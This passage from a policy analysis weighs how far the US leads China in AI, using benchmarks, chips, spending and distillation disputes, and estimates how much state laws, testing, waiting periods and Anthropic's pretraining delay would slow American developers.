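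Other sources report almost no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap reached about 3 percent after DeepSeek released another model in September. It adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has placed several Chinese models close to the frontier.

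Alvin Graylin has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he estimates that the United States leads China by two to three months, down from 12 to 14.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's own results show how the choice of test can make the gap look large or small. It compared V4 with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation:

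| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting software tools in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

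Easy tests understate the differences between models, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to score higher. On the science questions, V4 scored only six points lower but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

A model can also score misleadingly well on public tests if its developer trained it on the questions or similar ones. PortBench is private and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and V4 did much worse on both. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing V4 fail.

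To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. American models had covered most of that distance in eight months, so a large gap in ability can amount to a short gap in time.

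Percentages depend even more on the scale. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Stanford index put the U.S. lead at 2.7 percent in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first globally. Some leaderboards ask people which of two answers they prefer, then use the results to rate models on a scale like the one used for chess players. If the best models score about 1,500 on such a scale, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and people prefer the better model's answer about 56 percent of the time. These ratings reflect what ordinary users notice, so they reveal little about abilities that few users ask for, such as breaking into a computer network.

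Even the length of the American lead in months depends on when somebody measures it. Suppose American companies release a better model every six months and a Chinese company matches each one eight months later. On the day of a Chinese release, the best Chinese model equals an American model that is eight months old. Just before the next Chinese release, it equals one that is 14 months old, although neither country has changed speed.

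All these comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic initially judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Chinese companies that win users by publishing their models probably have less reason to hold them back. If so, the gap between the best American and Chinese models is larger than the tests measure.

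The gap also varies by skill and is especially wide in hacking, where a better model can most quickly be used as a weapon. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on tests by British and American government evaluators in July. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

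K3's weakness is only partly reassuring. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block hacking requests. A criminal may prefer a weaker model that never refuses to a stronger one whose owner can close the criminal's account.

Estimates by CAISI and Epoch AI suggest that the United States led China by roughly six to eight months on difficult work in the first half of 2026. These estimates deserve the most weight because they are based on many tests and a clearly described comparison. For tasks such as writing an email or answering a customer, the lead may already have been too small to matter.

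### Money, chips and electricity

Chinese developers stay this close while spending far less. Graylin estimated each country's spending in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. China has the advantage in factories and electricity, as Klaassen and McDonald (2026) emphasize in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*.

| | United States | China |
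|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, from the 2026 Stanford index | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI, Graylin's estimate | More than $1 trillion | $50 billion to $80 billion |
| Electricity demand added in a year | About 130 terawatt-hours | About 600 terawatt-hours |
| Manufacturing workers | 13 million | 105 million |

The first row exaggerates the difference because private investment excludes government money, which is important in China. But even on Graylin's broader figures, the United States spends at least 12 times as much. Its lead is only modest, partly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Graylin's rule of thumb is that ten times the computing power might halve a model's errors, whereas a better algorithm can do the same at little cost. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, which does not improve the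 next model.

China's main shortage is of advanced chips. Graylin describes Chinese chips as one to two generations behind the best Western ones, and the computer scientist Tang Jie of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China still has to catch up in high-end chips. Chinese chips also use several software systems, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each. Chinese developers can overcome these problems. According to Graylin, a food-delivery company trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. He considers the model a few months behind American ones.

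Many Chinese developers have relied on American chips rented in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to restrict this access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

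The lead may therefore be growing again. At the end of November, the commentator Parekh estimated that it was growing from between three and six months to nine months. He wrote only ten days after the rule took effect, so his estimate is closer to a prediction than a measurement. Chips would also matter more if AI systems did most AI research, because a company with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many artificial researchers.

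### Who uses AI more

Many customers care more about price than about small differences in benchmark scores. CAISI found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and Graylin says that Chinese models launched early in 2026 cost about a tenth as much as the American frontier models they nearly matched. In the 30 days to early October, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that sells programmers access to many companies' models. But usage on OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

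Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in deployment. They point out that it installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and that DeepSeek's models have spread to 260 hospitals. They also cite surveys in which 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and do not need anything close to a frontier model. They describe Agent Hospital as treating thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy, but it began as a simulation in which the patients were also AI agents. China clearly has more factories that could use AI, but that does not show that its companies already get more value from it.

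The American government has trouble using the models American companies build. Graylin writes that the most demanding security approval for a military supplier can take over a year. He also cites reports that planners of American operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are correct, the planners' model was further behind the best American models than the best Chinese models were.

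### How a lead wears away

A lead in AI is hard to keep because much of it consists of ideas. A published paper lets a rival skip the experiments that failed. Even without a paper, competitors can see from a new model that something can be done and decide where to spend their money.

Competitors can take an open-weight model and train it further, so they gain more than ideas from its release. American companies benefit from this too. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, presented as its own a model that turned out to be a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Graylin argues that Chinese laboratories publish so much that they have become unpaid research departments for American ones.

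Some AI know-how spreads through theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stealing a model itself would close the gap immediately, at least until its owner finished the next one.

The main dispute is over distillation, which does not require breaking into a developer's systems. A developer sends thousands of difficult questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They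 translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model. They needed to ask each expensive question only once and could then reuse the answer indefinitely.

Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips. A developer that relies on it will also tend to stay behind, because it must wait for someone else to build a better model to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could discourage original work. Distillation might also help explain K3's poor results in hacking, because American companies try to block hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy.

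### The accusation of September 2026

American complaints about distillation go back to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Anthropic described larger campaigns in February 2026, and the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" efforts that April.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation was "the core" of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted.

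*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had disguised their requests by sending them through several routes and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers. The agencies also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered it.

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the accusations unfounded and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry instead argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including Americans, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

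The commerce ministry has a point about distillation, which is not in itself illegal and which developers routinely use on their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing systems without permission, and a company that follows the rules has little need to disguise its requests. Reuters reported that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm promise.

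Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who knew the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Graylin finds the American view implausible because about half the world's AI researchers come from China.

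In November, Z.ai failed to release its next flagship model on schedule, and a person familiar with the project told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This suggests that copying mattered to Z.ai, but the new chip rules could delay the model further, which would make it hard to separate the two causes. The same month, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. If that is true, the company can also make progress by designing its models better.

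### What Chinese plans say about AGI

Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. A country racing to AGI would presumably mention it in its plans. The initiative is about putting AI to work in industry and public services. Graylin says it aims to get AI into 70 percent of Chinese industry and later 90 percent, with government incentives for companies.

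China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording does not commit the government to a date, budget or method. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so it does not necessarily refer to a machine that equals people at everything. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that made countries powerful through widespread use.

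The Chinese state has not brought the country's computing power under one project, a step that Transformer considers necessary for any serious government effort to build AGI. Chinese AI companies mostly compete with one another. Z.ai earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent by selling access abroad. Graylin says the government knew little about DeepSeek's work until R1 made the company famous in January 2025.

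Some company heads are more ambitious than the plans. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu of Alibaba told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a self-improving superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, but the biggest American companies spend more than that in a single year.

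### The case that America is racing alone

In the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues against the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. He and a past co-author on the subject, who wrote the Transformer history, accept that the countries compete but deny that China has entered the contest American strategists describe.

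Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing, but toward efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Several prominent ones believe AGI will need a body to act on the world, so they doubt that building ever larger language models is the right approach.

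Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In his version, America is hunting the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares, the everyday profits from using AI. The comparison shows that the two countries may want different things, but it fails because a hunter who goes after the stag alone never catches it, while there is no known reason why a country could not build superintelligence alone. If America could, China would have made a serious mistake by choosing the hares.

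China's willingness to let companies give away their best models is better evidence that it isn't racing to AGI. A government that expected AGI to decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to let Moonshot publish K3 for American companies to download. China has also required companies to seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington allowed the sales. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that China had bought none by spring 2026. A country in a hurry to reach AGI would probably buy the best chips it could get. China seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, which will take years to produce results.

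### Reasons to think China is racing

In a 2017 plan, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That goal is different from being first to AGI, but only one country can achieve it. American officials are therefore describing a real contest when they use "race" to mean competition over markets and technical standards.

The armed forces also compete. China's 2019 defense white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu's summary of a report by American China hawks, gives their view that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. The hawks add that delays and heavy energy use have so far prevented wide deployment. Such programs support the military case against falling behind, which does not depend on AGI.

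Low spending is ambiguous evidence about whether China is racing. Chinese companies might buy fewer chips because they do not want AGI badly enough, or because the United States will not sell them the chips. China's refusal of the H200 is more informative than its budgets because China could have had more chips and hesitated.

China could be racing even though it has no national AGI project. The United States has no such project, yet people describe OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as racing. If a few Chinese companies are trying to build AGI as fast as they can, China could produce it without the government deciding to. Graylin counts only one or two such companies, but Transformer names three whose chief executives have said they aim to build AGI.

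A government may also leave something out of its published plans to keep it secret. This is hard to disprove, though a secret project would need large data centers, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, who would suddenly stop publishing. American officials have not made public any evidence of such a project. Graylin concedes that the Chinese state can direct private companies when it thinks national interests are at stake, and that it has recently pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. China could therefore start racing quickly, even if it is not racing today.

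In 2026 there were some signs that China was moving closer to racing. The Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI, which the AI+ Initiative had not, and Moonshot and Z.ai turned to models with about 3 trillion parameters, relying on size much as American laboratories had. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek described himself as part of an arms race. These signs suggest greater ambition in companies more than a change in national policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if reaching AGI first is the main aim of its policy on frontier AI. By that definition, the public evidence suggests that China's government is not racing, though some of its companies probably are.

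### How a false belief in a race could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of an AI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, gave the example of a healthy bank that collapses because its customers hear a rumor that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave after counting the benefits of cooperation show how this could happen. With those payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Suppose that China intends to hold back, but American officials mistakenly put the chance of this at 20 percent, so the United States races. China now gets a payoff of 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back, so it races too, and American officials conclude that they were right. Both governments acted reasonably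 given their beliefs, but they ended up in a race that neither wanted.

Something similar happened with the missile gap. After the Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force, they built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. McNamara said in 1967 that the Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one. The Soviet Union had other reasons too, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

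Something like the first steps may already have happened with AI. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. When it came out, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant pointed out that this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. American chip controls have also encouraged China to develop its own chips, which Graylin expects to weaken US influence over China in future negotiations.

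Graylin says American policy even helped create DeepSeek. Its founder could not buy the best chips, so his engineers found ways to train good models on worse ones. He could hire excellent graduates partly because the United States had made it hard for them to study there.

American fears explain only part of China's push in chips and AI. In 2015, seven years before the sweeping American controls, the Made in China 2025 program called for greater self-sufficiency in chips, and in 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI. China would have built up both industries anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with more foreign parts.

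Even if China is not racing to AGI now, it could start later, so evidence about its intentions goes out of date. It would be especially informative if the government pooled the country's chips in one project, set a date for AGI, or stopped companies from publishing their best models. The American rule of November 2026 makes pooling more likely, because a government whose companies have too few chips has a good reason to decide who gets them. If China does pool its chips, observers will need to work out whether it has joined a race to AGI or is only rationing the chips it has left.

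## What safety rules cost in speed

If the United States leads China by six to eight months, a few rules that each delayed American companies by two months would use up the whole lead. Protecting the lead would not be a reason to reject a rule that delayed them by only two days. Officials who say that regulation would let China win seldom estimate how long the delay would be.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the case for trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that this trade makes a country more secure only if three assumptions hold. The country's lead must last, or it accepts permanent risks for a temporary gain. Safety rules must slow developers enough to matter. And reaching the frontier first must add more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri rejects all three. How long a lead lasts and how much security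 it brings depend on rivals and weapons, but how much rules slow developers depends on the rules themselves, which differ enormously.

The kind of delay matters as much as its length. If the government tests every new American model for 30 days before release, while the developer works on the next one, each model comes out a month late. A seven-month lead in released models shrinks to six months and stays there, because the delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. But a rule that slows research by a tenth sets the developer back by more than a month every year it is in force.

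### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

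New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to drop that ban, so neither state requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

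Complying with these laws mainly takes staff time. A company with $50 billion in revenue that hired 20 people at $500,000 each to comply would spend $10 million a year, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. The true cost is probably lower, because the largest developers published safety plans before any law required them to. This work is unlikely to delay a model by more than a few days.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, report serious incidents and send regulators a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, but they do not have to wait for approval. Breaking the act is the larger financial risk, since the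 fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

### Testing and licensing

Testing takes longer, though companies already do some of it by choice. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, having spent much of that time testing and adjusting it. GPT-4 was still the best model available when it was released. In 2026, a seven-month wait would erase roughly the whole American lead in released models, so any legally required testing would have to be much faster.

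American law does not yet require government testing of AI models before release, but some senators want to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. How much it slowed companies would depend on how long officials took to decide and how often they blocked a model. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have to build and maintain a way to do this, but the power would delay them little unless the government used it.

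A license causes more delay because the company must wait for approval, rather than going ahead unless the regulator objects. Abiri cites American drug regulation as evidence that such reviews can become faster. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before a 1992 law gave the regulator more money and set deadlines. After further reforms in 2012, it took about 9.9 months. But a ten-month review would still be longer than the American lead in AI.

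Regulators also know far less about testing AI than about testing drugs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests that outside assessors could eventually hold each company below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing one. Nobody can yet measure such risks precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 3. Lifland and his colleagues admit that the assessments would be subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

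AI development can also be slow without a licensing law. No company could have planned for the White House's ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Why a six-week delay may cost two or three days

How much a delay slows a company depends on which work stops. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

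The AI Futures Project calculated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The main reason, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its researchers can keep testing new methods in November and December and use what they learn when training begins in January, so the model should be better than the one they would have started in November. Later models therefore need not be six weeks late.

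The researchers do lose six weeks of help from the new model. If it would make their work 6 percent faster than the old one does, a 42-day delay loses them 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5, days of progress. The 6 percent is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project used a more detailed model, but the calculation shows how customers may get the next Claude six weeks late while much more powerful AI arrives only a few days later than it would have.

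China therefore gains much less than six weeks from the delay, but safety researchers also gain much less than six weeks before AI becomes dangerous. Engineers protecting the model's weights get the full six weeks, because nobody can steal the weights until the model exists.

Lifland thinks the estimate, which covers only the pretraining delay, is slightly too low. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects. Moving them could slow research more than the delay does. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that it could extend the pretraining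 delay beyond January. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow the researchers working on the next one.

### Waiting periods, caps and a pause

A shorter wait can cost more time than Anthropic's six weeks if it applies to every model, like the company's own 14-day wait before using a new model in research or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants by law. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of all these measures:

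| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
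| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | A year until AI begins to improve itself explosively |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Research slows but does not stop during each wait, because the company can still use its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delays add up because the waiting period applies to every new generation of models.

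All these figures depend on the assumption that AI will soon do most AI research. If it does not, researchers lose less by waiting for a new model. The forecasters also want a much longer slowdown, which gives them some reason to stress how little the modest measures achieve. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is even less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

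But people who worry about China can use the same estimates. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a two-month delay would use up a quarter to a third of a lead of six to eight months, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months about two fifths to four fifths. On these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would seriously affect the race, but SB 53 would hardly matter.

SB 27, a bill State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would turn two of these ideas into law. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research from April 2027, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", though they have advised one of its sponsors and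 strongly support it.

They also describe ways around the cap. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and companies may soon be able to do the same research with smaller models. While a large developer had to wait to use its newest model for AI research, start-ups could use that model and sell the developer the results. Independent auditors would not have to check how companies used their computing power until October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

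A company may not lose much money at first under a cap on research, because it can use the spare chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's August proposals include a temporary pause in which companies would devote all their computing power to customers and none to training. But the United States could lose up to a month of its lead for every month of the pause, which is part of why Amodei rejects one. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. His argument depends on how China responds and doesn't assume that the loss of lead would be small.

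### Evidence from other industries

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation, but most of his evidence comes from outside AI.

Abiri's strongest example is environmental regulation. The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, holds that a strict but flexible standard makes companies look for better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. Abiri credits California's rules on zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla. But over decades, those rules rewarded carmakers for improving the very thing legislators wanted. A rule on AI safety might similarly produce better ways to monitor models without making them more capable any sooner. One of the reviews Abiri cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, reaches a milder conclusion than he does. It found that environmental rules generally have small effects on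 competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This supports the view that good rules cost companies little, but not that the savings exceed the cost of complying.

Financial regulation is a closer comparison. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and it authorized participants 40 percent sooner than under its standard process. But this compares a fast form of regulation with a slow one, so it doesn't show that companies move faster with regulation than without it. Participants also raised more money, perhaps partly because the regulator chose promising companies.

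Abiri's evidence about AI itself is thin. IBM reported that shared standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58 percent. This is a company's account of its own paperwork, so it is little help in judging tests for dangerous capabilities. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main stimulus to growth, but they meant growth in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

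Abiri admits that bad rules can be expensive. He cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and that 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. That is sensible, but legislators still have to judge whether a bill's rules will be good or bad before they pass it.

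If a lead lasts only seven months, it is not worth giving up safety for, as Abiri argues, but a three-month delay would also use up a much larger share of it than of a five-year lead. He could reply that losing a short lead matters less, because the United States could catch up as quickly as China did. He concedes that even a year's lead might justify giving up safety if it brought decisive benefits, such as time to secure critical infrastructure.

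### Why one country can gain by regulating alone

Some rules are worth having regardless of how they affect the AI race. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Cass Sunstein (2026), a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations during the Obama administration, makes this case against people who want to wait for China. The United States limits soot from its power plants without waiting for China, because the soot harms Americans. Sunstein argues that it should not wait for China before holding AI companies liable for fraud or libel either. He adds that a new AI commission could extend this protection to property and cybersecurity, and that its benefits would not depend on Chinese law.

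Greenhouse gases are a harder case because they mix in the atmosphere, so every country's emissions harm all the others. Sunstein argues that cutting American emissions still helps Americans, since each ton does some damage and burning less fuel also makes the air cleaner. Acting first may also encourage other countries to follow. He supports an AI commission if it protects against serious domestic risks, does not stifle desirable innovation and does not endanger American interests.

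Most of the disagreement is about the last condition, because opponents of regulation think that slowing American AI does endanger American interests. Sunstein recognizes that this could happen if a rule against models that can attack computer networks also held back the models that defend them.

The comparison with pollution weakens when users can switch from the regulated product to a foreign one. If a rule requires American companies to stop their models from helping hackers, some hackers will switch to a Chinese model that anyone can download. The rule still protects people from hackers who do not switch, and from accidents with American models. But it prevents fewer attacks than one would expect from American models' share of past attacks.

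Matt Reardon raised a more basic objection in a comment on Sunstein's essay. A ton of carbon does about the same damage whoever emits it, so a country can weigh the costs and benefits of each small reduction. But if the first country to reach some level of AI becomes dominant, a small delay could change the outcome. Sunstein's argument works well for fraud, privacy and most cybercrime, but for limits on training it works only if a lead brings gradual advantages, as James Fearon expects, rather than sudden dominance.

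### Whether slowing America would slow China

American restraint would put the country at less of a disadvantage if it also slowed Chinese developers. They would have weaker American models to distill and, as Lifland and colleagues add, fewer American ideas to steal. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarizes an analysis that compares America to a speedboat and China to a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

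How much time this gains depends on how closely the two are tied together. Let L be the American lead in months and d the fraction of any American slowdown that China shares. If American companies lose x months of progress every month, Chinese companies lose dx, so the lead shrinks by x(1 − d) every month. It disappears after L/(x(1 − d)) months, by which time the American companies have gained x times as many months for safety work:

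extra time = L / (1 − d)

If the United States has a seven-month lead and China's progress doesn't depend on American progress, safety rules can delay the United States by seven months before China catches up. If China shares half the slowdown, the figure rises to 14 months, and if China shares four fifths, it rises to 35. If China shared all of the slowdown, it would never catch up.

Nobody knows the value of d, and it would probably change during a slowdown. Chinese developers have not yet copied everything in today's American models, so they could keep catching up after American progress slowed. The slowdown might not fully affect them until they had nearly caught up. They would also have more reason to do original research.

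Policies that protect America's lead may also make China's progress less dependent on America's. Amodei wants to stop distillation and prevent theft, which would lengthen the lead but also remove the link that makes China slow down when America does. That could still be a good trade. Chhabra estimates that ending distillation would extend the lead to about 18 months, more than the 14 months gained in the example where China shares half the slowdown. But a government should not count on both an 18-month lead and a rival that slows down whenever America does.

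A rule's effect on competition with China also depends on which use of a model it delays. Under SB 27, a company could sell access to a new model while waiting to use it in its own frontier research. A Chinese developer that got access through an intermediary could then use the model in research before the company that built it did. Delaying the public release instead would leave Chinese companies less to copy while American research continued.

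### The rules China puts on its own developers

China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does in some respects. It adopted rules for recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and for generative AI in July 2023. Companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they are to test the model on at least 2,000 questions and make it refuse at least 95 percent of a set it should not answer. The risks they must cover include discrimination and false information, as well as content that violates "core socialist values".

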